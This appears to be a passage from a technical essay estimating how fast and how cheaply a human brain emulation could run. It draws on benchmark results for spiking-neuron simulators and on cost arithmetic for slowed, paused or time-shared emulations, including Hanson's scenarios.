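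The largest case in the predictions has 100 million neurons on 10,000 processes, or 10,000 neurons per process. A chip in the memo's fleet holds more than 400 times as many neurons as one of those processes. It therefore has far more computing to do between exchanges, and latency would become the main limit later than the predictions show.

Network bandwidth was never the main bottleneck in any of their cases, but it may be for a whole brain. In a human-sized model where each neuron fires once per second, about 8.6 million neurons fire in each step. If the synapses were scattered at random over 20,000 chips, each neuron would have targets on nearly a tenth of the chips, and each chip would receive about 820,000 spikes per step. At four bytes per spike, that is 33 GB per second in real time and 330 GB per second at S = 10. A LineShine node can exchange at most 381 GB per second in both directions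 combined.

### Waiting for the slowest processor

An average cycle time doesn't show how unevenly the work is divided. On the Graphcore chips, all cores have to finish an operation before any can start the next. Schöfmann and colleagues calculated that their 35,328 threads (separate streams of instructions, six to a core) each handle an average of 2.7 active synapses per step. In the arrangement used for their fastest run, the busiest thread handles about 18, nearly seven times the mean. Spreading the synapses without their grouping scheme would reduce that to about 12, but threads would then have to search more incoming spikes for the ones they need, up to about 10 per step instead of 4.

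Adding processors makes this imbalance relatively worse. When synapses are spread evenly and neurons fire independently, the load on a thread follows the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, unrelated events. Doubling the number of threads would halve the mean load to 1.35 synapses, but the busiest thread's load would fall only from 11.8 to about 8.7, shortening the longest delivery by about a quarter. The effect matters only when the machine divides the work very finely.

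The number of spikes also varies from step to step. Rhodes and colleagues counted the spikes that the microcircuit produced in each 0.1 ms step. Over a short stretch of steady activity, the excitatory neurons together averaged 17 spikes per step with a peak of 55, and the inhibitory neurons averaged 8.3 with a peak of 38. The artificial starting conditions produced more than 4,000 spikes in the first step. A machine that could handle only the average number of spikes would fall behind whenever many neurons fired together.

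SpiNNaker has a fixed deadline for each step, so its designers had to plan for those peaks. When the simulation runs in real time, each core has 100 microseconds per step, or 20,000 ticks of its clock. A neuron takes 1.05 microseconds to update, so Rhodes and colleagues gave each neuron core 64 neurons. The core updates them all within 70 microseconds, sending out spikes as it goes. Other cores process the incoming spikes. One handles the inhibitory spikes and two share the excitatory ones, so that no core handles the whole peak. Ten microseconds before the step ends, these cores stop processing spikes and begin copying their results to shared memory. The program discards any spikes still waiting.

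Throwing spikes away keeps the simulation on time but changes its result, and an emulation that did this often might stop behaving like the original brain. Alternatively, the step can run past its deadline, which preserves the result.

The clocks on SpiNNaker's boards drift apart because their crystals differ slightly. A correction signal every two seconds kept the clocks of a 12-board machine aligned to within 5 microseconds. A 5-microsecond difference is a small part of a real-time step, but at S = 20 it would be the entire step. A machine doesn't need matching clocks if its processors wait for one another's messages, but the waiting takes time.

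At human scale, the brain's uneven anatomy also affects communication. In Feng and colleagues' simulation, the average message between processes contained 357 bytes and the largest 53,320. They attribute such differences to regions that fire more or have denser connections, which make some processes communication hotspots.

Exchanging spikes less often reduces part of the waiting. If the time a processor needs varies at random from step to step, slow and fast steps partly cancel out. The total time for ten steps varies only about three times as much as the time for one, so exchanging spikes every ten steps cuts the waiting per step to roughly a third. It does not reduce the waiting caused by a processor that is always slow because it holds a very active region.

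### The memo's limits at 5, 10 and 100 times real time

According to the memo, an emulation could run at up to about five times real time, ten times is unlikely with 20,000 chips, and speeds beyond about a hundred times could not be reached with any number of chips. All three estimates are based on the deadline for a 0.1 ms step.

With 4.3 million neurons per chip and 345 operations per neuron, the neuron arithmetic for one step takes 11 microseconds at the H100's half-precision rate of about 130 trillion operations per second. A speedup of 5 allows 20 microseconds per step, leaving 9 for synapses and communication. At a speedup of 10, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short for the neuron arithmetic alone. At a speedup of 100, it lasts 1 microsecond, which the memo compares to a single round trip across the network.

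The fivefold figure has little margin. At 32-bit precision the neurons would take 22 microseconds, limiting the speed to 4.5 times real time even if communication were instantaneous, and the memo acknowledges that voltages near the firing threshold need more than half precision. The doubling exchange takes 16 microseconds and would not fit in the remaining 9, though a three-round exchange might. These figures also exclude memory traffic, which would probably hold the same fleet below real time.

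The tenfold limit comes from cost. The memo sets the fleet at 20,000 chips because that many can store the model, but an owner could buy 40,000 and halve the arithmetic time to 5.5 microseconds. As long as speed doubled too, each subjective hour would use no more chip-hours. Once speed grows more slowly than the number of chips, each subjective hour becomes more expensive. In the three-round column of the table above, going from 20,000 to 160,000 chips triples the speed and makes each subjective hour 2.6 times as expensive. With the doubling exchange, the same expansion adds only about 30% to the speed and makes each subjective hour six times as expensive.

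The hundredfold limit comes from latency, and adding chips cannot raise it. It applies to one way of organising communication between chips on current networks, and a different organisation could change it. The memo's estimate of the delay is too low because it counts one trip across the network, whereas spreading spikes among 20,000 chips takes several. That would limit the speedup to about 30 or even 6. But the memo also assumes that all the chips must synchronise after every 0.1 ms step, which is more often than necessary. If every signal between chips took at least 1 ms of biological time to arrive, a speedup of 100 would leave 10 microseconds per exchange.

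### Longer delays between distant regions

The shortest delay in a model can be far below the typical one. In the microcircuit described by Rhodes and colleagues, the delays of excitatory connections average 1.5 ms with a standard deviation of 0.75 ms, and those of inhibitory connections average half as long with half the spread. Under those distributions, at most about 4% of excitatory and 6% of inhibitory synapses have the shortest delay of 0.1 ms, but these synapses force an exchange in every step. Rounding all delays below 1 ms up to 1 ms would reduce the exchanges tenfold, but it would change about a quarter of the excitatory delays and three quarters of the inhibitory ones, which could alter the network's behaviour.

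Cremonesi and Schürmann calculated the effect of a longer minimum delay, which reduces the number of exchanges without changing the number of spikes. In their calculations, communication time kept falling as the delay grew, while computation became slightly faster at first, through better use of the cache, and then stopped improving.

The microcircuit covers only a square millimetre. Signals between distant parts of the brain take longer to arrive, and a simulator can use that time without altering the model. In the human-scale simulation by Feng and colleagues, the delay on messages between processes averaged 75.7 steps and ranged from 1 to 354. If a step is 0.1 ms, the average is 7.6 ms. The program sorts outgoing spikes by the step in which they must arrive. In each cycle it sends the urgent ones first, then uses spare network capacity to send spikes due later. It holds these later spikes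 back when too many packets are in transit. A spike that arrives early waits in a queue until its step, so sending it early doesn't change the result.

The simulation ran 59 to 262% faster with this method than with standard collective operations. Part of the gain is unrelated to delays and comes from sending spikes only to processes that have targets for them. The standard operation sends every spike to every process, which must then discard those with no targets there.

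If nearby processors exchange spikes often and distant ones rarely, the speedup has to satisfy two conditions:

S ≤ d_near / L_near and S ≤ d_far / L_far

Here d is the shortest delay between processors at that range, and L is the time an exchange at that range takes. The table gives the limit from the second condition for the two kinds of global exchange described earlier, assuming that computation takes no time.

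| Shortest delay between distant processors | Doubling exchange (16 microseconds) | Three-round exchange (3.2 microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 6 | 31 |
| 1 ms | 62 | 310 |
| 5 ms | 310 | 1,600 |

Long delays could therefore raise the global limit well above 100, and the first condition would then limit the speed. Any division of the brain among processors will separate some neighbouring neurons that have short delays between them. If those delays are 0.1 ms, the processors on both sides of the boundary have to exchange spikes in every step. The exchange takes only one hop, but a hop of 1.07 microseconds alone limits the speedup to 93. Going faster requires faster links between neighbouring processors, or boundaries that few short connections cross.

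### Keeping neighbours together and routing in hardware

How much a designer can gain by choosing boundaries carefully depends on the wiring. A randomly connected network has no good places to divide it. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) notes that each neuron's connections in such a network are scattered over thousands of parallel processes. The microcircuit has this problem because its neurons connect at random within and between populations, regardless of distance. It is therefore a hard test of communication for its size, and a real brain might be easier to divide.

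The simulation by Feng and colleagues, which takes its long-range wiring from brain scans, gives some idea of the benefit of keeping neighbours together. It ran about 295,000 processes, 16 on each node. On average, a process sent spikes to about 19,000 others, or 6% of the total, but the best-connected one sent them to 31%. Keeping neighbours together can thus remove most of the pairs that have to communicate, but a typical process still has thousands of partners. It can also overload a few processors by putting an entire highly active region on them.

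The third way to save time is to exchange spikes without using software. SpiNNaker sends each spike as a small packet that identifies the neuron that fired. Each chip's router looks up the identity in a table, then copies the packet to any of six neighbouring chips and any of the cores on its own chip. The processors don't have to pack lists of spikes or take part in a collective operation. Rhodes and colleagues suggest that such a machine could keep running in real time as the simulated network grew.

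Distance limits this approach because a packet passes through one router after another. According to the paper, the transit time grows with the machine, and in an extreme case packets could arrive in the wrong step. A square of 20,000 such chips would have about 141 on a side, so crossing it would take at least 70 microseconds at 500 nanoseconds per router, not counting the links between boards. If neurons at opposite edges had a delay of 0.1 ms between them, the emulation could barely exceed real time. But if the chips followed the layout of the brain, those neurons would also be far apart in the modeled brain, and a delay of 5 ms between them would allow a speedup of about 70.

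## Speeds that have been measured

The fastest digital simulation of the cortical microcircuit ran 22.7 times faster than the brain, but it contained only 77,000 neurons. A simulation of 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, ran at least 65 times slower than the brain. Size explains much of the gap, but speed also depends on the neuron model, the time step and whether the synapses can change. Two speeds are comparable only if these match.

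### The cortical microcircuit benchmark

The microcircuit allows fair comparisons because everyone runs the same model. It has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, a time step of 0.1 ms, and synapses with fixed strengths. Researchers check a new simulator against an established one by comparing the firing rates in each population, the irregularity of spike timing, and the correlations between neurons. Two correct runs with different random wiring should agree on these statistics, though their individual spikes will differ.

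The table shows selected results from a list that Schöfmann and colleagues compiled. The years are those of publication.

| Year | Simulator | Hardware | RTF | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | NEST | 12 server nodes | 2.46 | 0.41 |
| 2018 | GeNN | One Tesla V100 GPU | 1.83 | 0.55 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker | 12 boards | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2021 | GeNN | One Titan RTX GPU | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| 2022 | NEST | 2 server nodes | 0.53 | 1.9 |
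| 2022 | CsNN | IBM INC-3000, 345 nodes | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 2023 | GeNN | One RTX 4090 GPU | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx | 35 FPGA boards | 0.05 | 20 |
| 2026 | Graphcore program | 4 chips | 0.044 | 22.7 |

Much of SpiNNaker's result came from changes to its software. In 2018 the same kind of machine had run the model 20 times slower than the brain. Rhodes and colleagues found that the random spikes standing in for input from other brain regions had overloaded it, with some cores receiving more than 300 packets per step. Spikes with delays above 1.6 ms also passed through extra cores, which held them until they were due. Rhodes and colleagues reached real time by dividing the work differently among the cores and using twice as many boards. The machine finished every step on schedule, not just on average, throughout several 12-hour runs.

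Ordinary server processors overtook it within a few years. Kurth and colleagues give the RTF for two nodes as 0.53 in their table and 0.59 in their text, so the simulation ran either 1.9 or 1.7 times as fast as real time. Their tests also showed how much speed depends on keeping data close to the processor. They spread the program's threads across a node so that each of the first 32 had a cache to itself, and the simulation slowed abruptly when they added a 33rd, which had to share one.

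Golosio and colleagues tested four GPUs with the program NEST GPU. The fastest, a consumer card called the RTX 4090, had an RTF of 0.39. The A100, an older data-centre chip, had an RTF of 0.73. Both figures are for runs that replaced outside input with a constant current. Supplying that input as random spikes made the runs 17 to 52% longer, depending on the card, so small differences between published results may reflect the input rather than the hardware. The RTF of 0.27 in the table comes from another program, GeNN, on the same RTX 4090.

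The neuroAIx system uses FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a particular task. Its dedicated routing circuits greatly increased its speed, to 20 times real time. But Schöfmann and colleagues point out that a new neuron model or network often requires generating the circuit design again.

The best RTF fell about 37-fold between 2018 and 2023, then by only about a tenth in the next three years. Schöfmann and colleagues report that, except on FPGA systems, RTF has fallen roughly with the square of a chip's feature size. The relationship is loose, since GeNN's RTF fell from 1.83 to 0.70 between two GPUs made with the same 12-nanometre process. They also say that modellers hope for a speedup of 100, more than four times the current record.

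### How the Graphcore simulation works

Schöfmann and colleagues kept all the synapses in memory beside the chips' cores, which avoids slow access to external memory. They still had to send each spike to the right cores without making every core examine every spike.

Their solution treats the 5,888 cores of four chips as a grid with 16 rows and 368 columns. Each core simulates about 13 neurons. The cores in a row form a source group, which pools the spikes of about 4,800 neurons into one list. The cores in a column form a target group, which stores all the synapses leading into its neurons, of which there are about 210. Each core stores only the synapses from its row's neurons to its column's neurons.

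When a neuron fires, a few cores in its row add its number to the row's list, and the chips send the list to all 368 cores in the row. Each core looks up the neuron in a table to find the synapses it holds for that neuron, about ten on average. It adds their weights to its own copy of the column's input buffer, in the slots for the time steps when the signals should arrive. The 16 cores in each column then sum their copies so that every neuron receives its full input. All the cores in a column are on the same chip, so this addition needs no traffic between chips.

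With more rows, each core needs a smaller lookup table, but the columns get taller and each core needs a larger input buffer. On four chips, the model did not fit in memory with 4 rows, or with 64 or more. Sixteen rows used the least memory and gave the fastest run.

Delivering spikes takes the largest share of each cycle, and updating neurons takes the smallest. Dividing the neurons among eight chips therefore saved little time, and the extra communication lowered the speedup to at most 15.6. A core can update two neurons at once, but it has to add synaptic weights one at a time because they go to scattered addresses. The results still passed the statistical checks when the weights were stored as 16-bit numbers, but the chip's smallest unit of memory is 32 bits, and the extra handling cancelled the gain.

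The timing excludes setup and the copying of spikes to the host computer. Building the lookup table took 130 seconds, while simulating 15 minutes of biological time took about 40 seconds. The setup time matters little in long runs, since a full biological day would take just over an hour to simulate, and the program can save the finished setup and reuse it.

### Simulations with billions of neurons

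*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) reports the human-scale run that Zanichelli and colleagues describe. The run simulated 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times per second, 79 seconds at 15 times per second and 119 seconds at 30.

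This network is easier to simulate than the microcircuit in several ways. It has about 560 synapses per neuron instead of 3,880, it leaves out synaptic delays, and its processors exchange spikes only once per biological millisecond. Its synapses don't learn, and the program can update its neurons in steps of 1 ms or 0.1 ms.

The longer step makes the results less accurate. In a test with 1,000 neurons, after one second, voltages computed in 1 ms steps differed by about 5% from those computed in 0.001 ms steps, and the errors tended to grow in longer runs. Lu and colleagues consider this acceptable because they compare the model with brain scans taken 0.8 seconds apart. An emulation would have to run for much longer without being corrected against scans.

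Lu and colleagues attribute most of this run's time to moving spikes between GPUs and reading memory. Network latency did not make it slow, since each exchange interval took 65 milliseconds of wall-clock time at an RTF of 65, while a message between modern supercomputer nodes takes about a microsecond. Because the brain's regions differ in size and connectivity, some GPUs also have more work than others, and all of them have to wait for the slowest. Assigning closely connected neurons to the same GPU cut the heaviest traffic between GPUs by up to half.

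Lower firing rates would shorten the running time only slightly. Between the runs with the lowest and highest firing rates, the rate rose more than fourfold, but the running time less than doubled. A straight line through those two results suggests that simulating one biological second would take nearly 50 seconds even if almost no neurons fired. This is a rough estimate, because the measurement at 15 spikes per second falls slightly below the line.

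The low speedup understates how much work the machine did. That work can be measured in synaptic events, each of which is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. If every region fired 7 times per second, the GPUs together processed about 5 trillion events per wall-clock second, more than 200 times as many as the Graphcore machine. However, each Graphcore chip processed about 5.4 billion events per second, compared with 370 million for each GPU.

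Other large simulations are harder to place on the same scale. Feng and colleagues summarize a 2025 simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, and give its estimated rate of arithmetic, 7.31 petaFLOP/s (7.31 × 10^15 operations per second), but no speedup. The simulation had 26 billion synapses and 9 million biophysical neurons, which are much more detailed than integrate-and-fire neurons. It used 145,728 nodes, so each node held only about 62 neurons, compared with 4.7 million simple neurons per node in Feng and colleagues' own human-scale simulation on LineShine.

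The LineShine simulation, published in 2026, has the most synapses of these, 100 trillion. It uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses of fixed strength. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because they thought the biological evidence was too weak to set its parameters across a whole brain. They report about 2,900 seconds of computing, but not the length of a time step or the biological time covered. The RTF would be about 290 if the run covered 10 biological seconds, and about 3 if it covered 1,000.

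The reported 24.44 petaFLOP/s measures how much arithmetic the processors did, so it doesn't settle the matter either. A less efficient program could do more arithmetic to simulate the same biological second. The simulation could use only about 1% of the theoretical peak arithmetic capacity of the nodes involved.

### What the simulated networks represent

None of these simulations emulates an individual brain. The microcircuit combines measurements from rats and cats into average connection probabilities, and each simulation uses these to generate its connections at random.

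Lu and colleagues came closer, because they built their network from brain scans of one of the paper's authors. The scans determined how many neurons to put in each small block of tissue and how likely neurons in different blocks were to connect. The program then drew the individual connections at random, so a second draw would produce a different network that represented him equally well.

They adjusted synapse strengths in a smaller network of 200 million neurons to match his brain activity, then transferred the results to the full-sized one. At rest, the simulated scan signals had an average correlation of 0.93 with the real ones. The fitting procedure used the same signals, so this is less impressive than it sounds. When they fed activity into the visual area and let it spread, the average correlation across the brain was 0.53. Neither result suggests that the network contains his memories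 or would make the decisions he would.

Random wiring also affects speed and memory, because a program can regenerate a random synapse from a short formula whenever a spike has to cross it, instead of storing it. Feng and colleagues tested this on a small part of their model and reduced memory use to 21.8% of the original. The IBM system in the benchmark table also generated its connections as it ran. An emulation could not do this for connections copied from a real brain, because no short formula would reproduce them. It would also have to store any changes that learning made to its synapses.

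### Analog hardware

All of these systems calculate a neuron's voltage step by step. BrainScaleS, developed at Heidelberg University, instead represents each neuron with an electronic circuit whose voltage follows similar equations. The circuits charge and discharge about 1,000 times faster than a cell membrane, so the network runs faster than the brain by the same factor. That speed comes from the design of the circuits and does not depend on how many neurons the machine has.

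The drawback of BrainScaleS-2 is how few synapses fit on a chip. According to Schöfmann and colleagues, each neuron circuit has 256 synapses, and the chip has 131,072. A neuron in the microcircuit needs about 3,880 synapses, which would take 16 circuits, and the full benchmark would need over 2,000 chips. At the same density, the 170 trillion synapses of the worked example would take about 1.3 billion chips.

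Connecting the chips would be difficult too. At 1,000 times real time, a spike with a biological delay of 0.1 ms has to arrive within 100 nanoseconds, and passing through a single SpiNNaker router takes five times that long. A digital simulation can pause until a late spike arrives, but analog circuits keep running, so the spike would reach its target at the wrong biological time and could change what the network did next.

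### Scaling the fastest result up to a human brain

The Graphcore result might seem to suggest that a human emulation could run 22.7 times faster than the brain if someone bought enough chips. One four-chip machine holds 300 million synapses, so the worked example needs

1.7 × 10^14 / 3 × 10^8 ≈ 570,000 machines,

or about 2.3 million chips. Each machine would hold as many synapses as it does now and about twice as many neurons. If the neurons fired as often as those in the microcircuit, each machine would have about as many spikes to deliver as before.

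But the machines would also have to exchange spikes. Suppose each still needed 4.4 microseconds per step for its own work, and a message between machines took 1.07 microseconds, as on LineShine. If the number of machines sharing data doubled in each round, an exchange would take 20 rounds, or about 21 microseconds. The whole step would take about 26 microseconds, for a speedup of about 4. A three-round exchange would raise the speedup to about 13 if sending the extra messages took no time. If delays between distant regions were long enough that each step had to wait for only one hop between neighbouring machines, the speedup could reach about 18.

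Even 18 looks optimistic. In the measurements, adding a second machine lowered the speedup to 15.6, although each machine then had half as much work. A real brain might be easier to divide among machines than the randomly connected microcircuit, but each machine would also have to communicate with many more others.

The chip count is probably too low as well. In the Graphcore program, a synapse takes 7 bytes, and each core's lookup table needs another 14 bytes for every neuron that might send it spikes. In the microcircuit, each such neuron has about ten synapses on a core, so the table takes much less memory than the synapses. In a whole brain, a distant neuron might have only one synapse on a core, and its table entry would take twice as much memory as the synapse.

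Long delays would need more memory too. The program reserves space for delays of up to 60 steps, which uses about 54 kB of each core's 639 kB. The longest delay in the LineShine simulation was 354 steps, and reserving space for delays that long would take over 300 kB, more than the core has left after storing its synapses and lookup table. Holding spikes in a queue until shortly before they are due would save much of this memory, but the program would have to manage the queue. Learning would also require more memory for each synapse.

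Schöfmann and colleagues have not yet tested a larger model on this hardware. They expect the next standard benchmarks, which have at least ten times as many neurons as the microcircuit, to be hard to fit into on-chip memory.

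## Running slower than real time, pausing and taking turns

The 86-billion-neuron simulation described above took more than a minute to cover each second of brain activity because its hardware couldn't run any faster. An owner might also run an emulation slowly on purpose, to save money. Slowing an emulation reduces the processing it needs per hour but doesn't shrink its stored state, so slowing it further eventually saves little.

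### What slowing down saves

Let c be the cost of the computing for one subjective hour, m the rent on the stored state per wall-clock hour, and s the speedup, in lower case here because it is usually a small fraction. In one wall-clock hour the emulation goes through s subjective hours, which costs cs + m. Dividing by s gives

cost per subjective hour = c + m/s

Slowing down therefore never makes a subjective hour cheaper. It only lowers the bill per wall-clock hour, by spreading the same thinking over a longer time. The two parts of the bill are equal at the speed

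s* = m / c

At speeds well above s*, halving the speed almost halves the hourly bill. At speeds well below s*, storage makes up nearly all of the bill, so halving the speed saves almost nothing and almost doubles the price of each subjective hour.

The 2026 memo on emulation and AI gives a price of $2 an hour for an H100 and about $20 per terabyte per month for standard cloud storage. An hour of real-time emulation on its central fleet of 20,000 chips therefore costs $40,000. Storing the unpruned state of 3.5 PB costs $70,000 a month, or $96 an hour, so s* is 96/40,000, or about 1/400.

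| Speed | Cost per wall-clock hour | Cost per subjective hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40,096 | $40,096 |
| 1/10 | $4,096 | $40,960 |
| 1/100 | $496 | $49,600 |
| 1/400 | $196 | $78,400 |
| 1/1,000 | $136 | $136,000 |
| 1/10,000 | $100 | $1 million |

For comparison, the memo gives the cost of a senior knowledge worker as $200 an hour. It also gives a lower emulation cost of $8,000 per subjective hour, for a fleet running at five times real time, but memory traffic would probably keep the fleet well below that speed.

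### Hanson's slowest speeds

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, used the same reasoning in 2015 to ask how slowly the slowest emulations would run, while finishing a book about a society of emulations, which he calls "ems". *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains the argument with two emulations, Anna and Ben. Anna runs twice as fast as Ben and needs twice the computing power, but about the same memory. Halving an emulation's speed is therefore often worthwhile until memory replaces computing as the main cost.

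Hanson used cost estimates from AI Impacts to put the slowest sensible speed between 10^-14 and 10^-6 of human speed, with a middle estimate of 10^-10. An emulation running at the middle speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced a little over a year. Grace gives the range of experienced time across these speeds as an hour to a thousand years, but the upper figure should be about 14,000 years.

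Neither Grace nor Hanson shows the division behind these speeds, but figures that AI Impacts published the same year give roughly the same results. *Cost of human-level information storage* (2015) puts the brain's contents at 10 to 100 terabytes and disk space at $30 per terabyte. Spread over five years, that storage costs $0.007 to $0.07 an hour. Grace (2015) had priced computing for three levels of detail from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, at $100,000 an hour for 10^18 operations per second, $1 billion for 10^22 and $1 trillion for 10^25. Dividing $0.07 by the two lower computing prices gives about 10^-6 and 10^-10, and dividing $0.007 by the highest gives about 10^-14.

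In *The Ghosts Of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that the ratio of storage cost to computing cost had apparently changed little in four decades, so it might be similar when emulations arrive. The trends in AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* roughly support him. Computing had become ten times cheaper about every 4 years and storage about every 4.6. If both rates had held for 40 years, s* would have risen about twentyfold, which is small beside a range of eight orders of magnitude. But according to the same page, storage prices had barely fallen since 2011. If computing keeps getting cheaper at the same rate and storage doesn't get cheaper, s* rises tenfold about every four years.

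### Why the new figure is so much higher

The memo's numbers put s* more than ten million times above Hanson's middle estimate. Three inputs account for the gap:

- The state is 35 times larger, at 3.5 PB instead of 100 terabytes.
- Storage is 40 times more expensive, because $30 per terabyte over five years is only $0.50 a month.
- Computing is 25,000 times cheaper, at $40,000 per subjective hour instead of $1 billion.

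Almost all of the third factor comes from the model, which needs about 17,000 times fewer operations than the 10^22 per second behind Hanson's middle estimate. If an emulation did need that many operations, s* would fall again by a similar factor. Cheaper chips explain very little of the difference. Grace's estimate was about 10^-13 dollars for one operation per second sustained for an hour. The memo's fleet costs $40,000 an hour and needs to perform about 6 × 10^17 operations per second, or about 0.7 × 10^-13 dollars on the same measure.

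Hanson's range also pairs the computing needs of detailed models with a small memory. AI Impacts (2015) explains that the storage figure assumes about one byte per synapse. A simulation that tracked enough chemistry to need 10^25 operations per second would surely need to store more than that, so the lowest speeds in the range are probably too low. AI Impacts also estimated computing costs from how fast a computer can follow links through a large network. By that measure, running a brain would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour in 2015, and s* would have been between about 1/24,000,000 and 1/67,000.

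The figure of 1/400 is also inconsistent, because it combines the unpruned model's 3.5 PB with a $40,000-an-hour fleet sized for a pruned model of 2 PB. For the pruned model, storage costs $55 an hour and s* is about 1/730. For the unpruned model, using the memo's fleet cost of $80,000 an hour, s* is about 1/830.

The price of storage matters more. AI Impacts counted only the disks, while cloud rent also covers buildings, electricity, backup copies and the provider's profit. The memo's rough estimate for buying 10 exabytes of storage is $100 million to $500 million, or $10 to $50 per terabyte. The 2015 price of $30 per terabyte falls in the middle of that range, so disks don't seem to have become much cheaper in eleven years. An owner who bought the disks for a 2 PB emulation and used them for five years would pay between $0.46 and $2.28 an hour, before electricity and repairs.

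| Inputs | Storage per hour | Computing per subjective hour | s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's middle estimate, reconstructed | $0.07 | $1 billion | 1/14 billion |
| AI Impacts, network-based computing cost | $0.007 to $0.07 | $4,700 to $170,000 | 1/24 million to 1/67,000 |
| Memo, 2 PB on purchased disks | $0.46 to $2.28 | $40,000 | 1/88,000 to 1/18,000 |
| Memo, 2 PB in cloud storage | $55 | $40,000 | 1/730 |
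| Memo, 3.5 PB in cloud storage | $96 | $40,000 | 1/400 |

The third row still compares purchased disks with rented chips. Purchased chips might also be cheaper than rented ones, which would raise s* again. At the memo's prices, the slowest sensible speed is between about 0.12% and 0.25% of human speed if the state is stored in the cloud, and between about 0.001% and 0.006% if it is stored on purchased disks.

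### Fewer processors, slower memory or shared machines

The formula prices computing and storage separately, but the price of an H100 includes its 80 GB of memory. At $2 an hour per chip, that memory costs about $18,000 per terabyte per month, roughly 900 times the price of cloud storage. How much an owner saves by running an emulation slowly therefore depends on whether its state can be moved from the chip's memory to cheaper storage.

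The simplest way to run slower, using fewer processors and keeping the state where it is, hardly works on chips like the H100, because the same chips store the synapses and handle the memory traffic. The worked example needs 34,000 H100s for storage and 12,000 to 36,000 for memory traffic in real time, and the owner pays for whichever number is larger. Below about 0.9 to 2.8 times real time, depending on how efficiently the chips read scattered data, memory capacity determines how many chips are needed. Running at a tenth of real time would then save some electricity but no chips, and each subjective hour would cost about ten times as much.

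A second approach keeps the synapses in cheap storage and fetches them as spikes arrive. The neurons' state, about 7 terabytes, fits on 86 chips, which rent for $172 an hour. But each spike now requires a fetch over a link to the storage. Kurth and colleagues joined their two computers with an HDR100 link, which nominally carries 100 gigabits, or 12.5 GB, per second in each direction. With one such link per chip, the 86 chips could move about 2 terabytes per second in both directions combined. Running the example in real time takes 11 PB per second, so it would run at about 1/5,000 of real-time speed. Chip rent alone would be $860,000 per subjective hour, compared with $68,000 for 34,000 chips running in real time.

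Fetching synapses one at a time is wasteful because a running brain uses the same ones over and over. In about half a second of biological time, spike delivery moves as many bytes as loading the emulation and saving it again. For longer runs, it is better to load the whole state into fast memory, run it there at full speed, and then save it.

The third approach does this with several emulations that take turns on one machine. While one runs, the others wait in storage. If 400 emulations share the memo's fleet, each averages 1/400 of the machine's speed, and their storage costs about $38,000 an hour in total, nearly as much as the machine. The formula describes this arrangement, as long as switching costs little. In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson warned that moving an emulation between machines could have substantial switching costs.

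### How long a swap takes

The time to load an emulation depends mostly on how many links work in parallel. The table compares the HDR100 link with a LineShine supercomputer node, which can move about 190 GB per second in each direction.

| Link speed | All 3.5 PB over one link | 80 GB per chip, one link for each chip |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 GB per second | 3.2 days | 6.4 seconds |
| 190 GB per second | 5.1 hours | 0.4 seconds |

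The last column doesn't depend on the size of the brain, because a larger brain fills more chips and so has more links. It assumes that the storage can keep up with the links. Filling every chip in 6.4 seconds would mean reading 3.5 petabytes from storage at about 550 terabytes per second. At only 10 terabytes per second, loading would take nearly six minutes.

Suppose that saving one emulation and loading the next takes 12.8 seconds. For switching to take up no more than a tenth of the machine's time, each turn has to last at least 115 seconds. A full round of 400 emulations then takes about 14 hours. With the slower storage, a switch takes almost 12 minutes and a turn has to last at least 105 minutes, so each emulation would run about once a month.

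An emulation on a weak machine runs slowly throughout, but one that takes turns thinks at full speed for two minutes and then stops for 14 hours. If it is watching the outside world, it sees the world jump ahead by 14 hours after each pause.

Some switches could be quicker because they move less data. In a 16-byte synapse record, the four-byte address stays the same unless the wiring changes, so a program that keeps the original file needs to write back only the other 12 bytes. The addresses could also stay in place when one copy of a person takes over from another with identical wiring.

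### Pausing and saved copies

A paused emulation has a speed of zero, so its owner pays only m. At cloud prices, storing 3.5 PB costs $840,000 a year. Purchased disks would cost $35,000 to $175,000 and last perhaps five years.

To resume exactly where it stopped, the program has to save the connections, every neuron's voltage and channel states, the short-term condition of every synapse, and the spikes that neurons have sent but that haven't yet arrived. The natural time to save is between two simulation cycles, when no processor is halfway through an update. A program that restores all of this can continue as if it had never paused, however long the pause was.

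The same file can serve as a backup or as the starting point for a copy. In Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), emulations save archive copies at least every five subjective minutes. On the memo's numbers, this is affordable if the owner keeps only the latest copy. Storing it costs $96 an hour, and a 6.4-second pause every five minutes takes about 2% of the machine's time. Running for five subjective minutes costs about $3,300, but storing each copy costs $70,000 a month, so an owner would have to delete most of the old copies or store only what had changed since the last one.

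### What slow runs are good for

Testing doesn't usually require real-time speed. A researcher checking whether a model reproduces ten minutes of recorded brain activity can wait about 17 hours for a run at 1/100 of real time. If something goes wrong, the researcher can return to a saved copy, change one thing and run the same stretch again. Slow hardware is enough to find errors that show up within seconds or minutes of biological time.

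In Hanson's scenario, emulations could also retire by slowing down to a speed they can afford. He expects them to become set in their ways after a few subjective centuries and lose their jobs to younger ones. Hanson compares these retirees to ghosts because they respond slowly, have little influence, and are easy for faster emulations to ignore.

The drawback is that the society around them may not last. At 10^-10 of human speed, a thousand years passes in about three subjective seconds. Grace observes that even if the emulation economy lasted that long, someone running so slowly would jump straight into whatever came next. A retiree at 1/400 of human speed would experience two and a half subjective years over the same thousand years, but at the memo's prices, each calendar year would cost $1.7 million and give them about 22 subjective hours. Hanson's version of retirement needs hardware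 far less expensive than today's.

### Why researchers want a hundredfold speedup

Slow simulations are of little use for studying processes that take the brain a long time. The table shows how long a simulation would take at four speeds, including the record speed for the cortical microcircuit.

| Biological time | 1/100 | 1 | 22.7 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 4.2 days | 1 hour | 2.6 minutes | 36 seconds |
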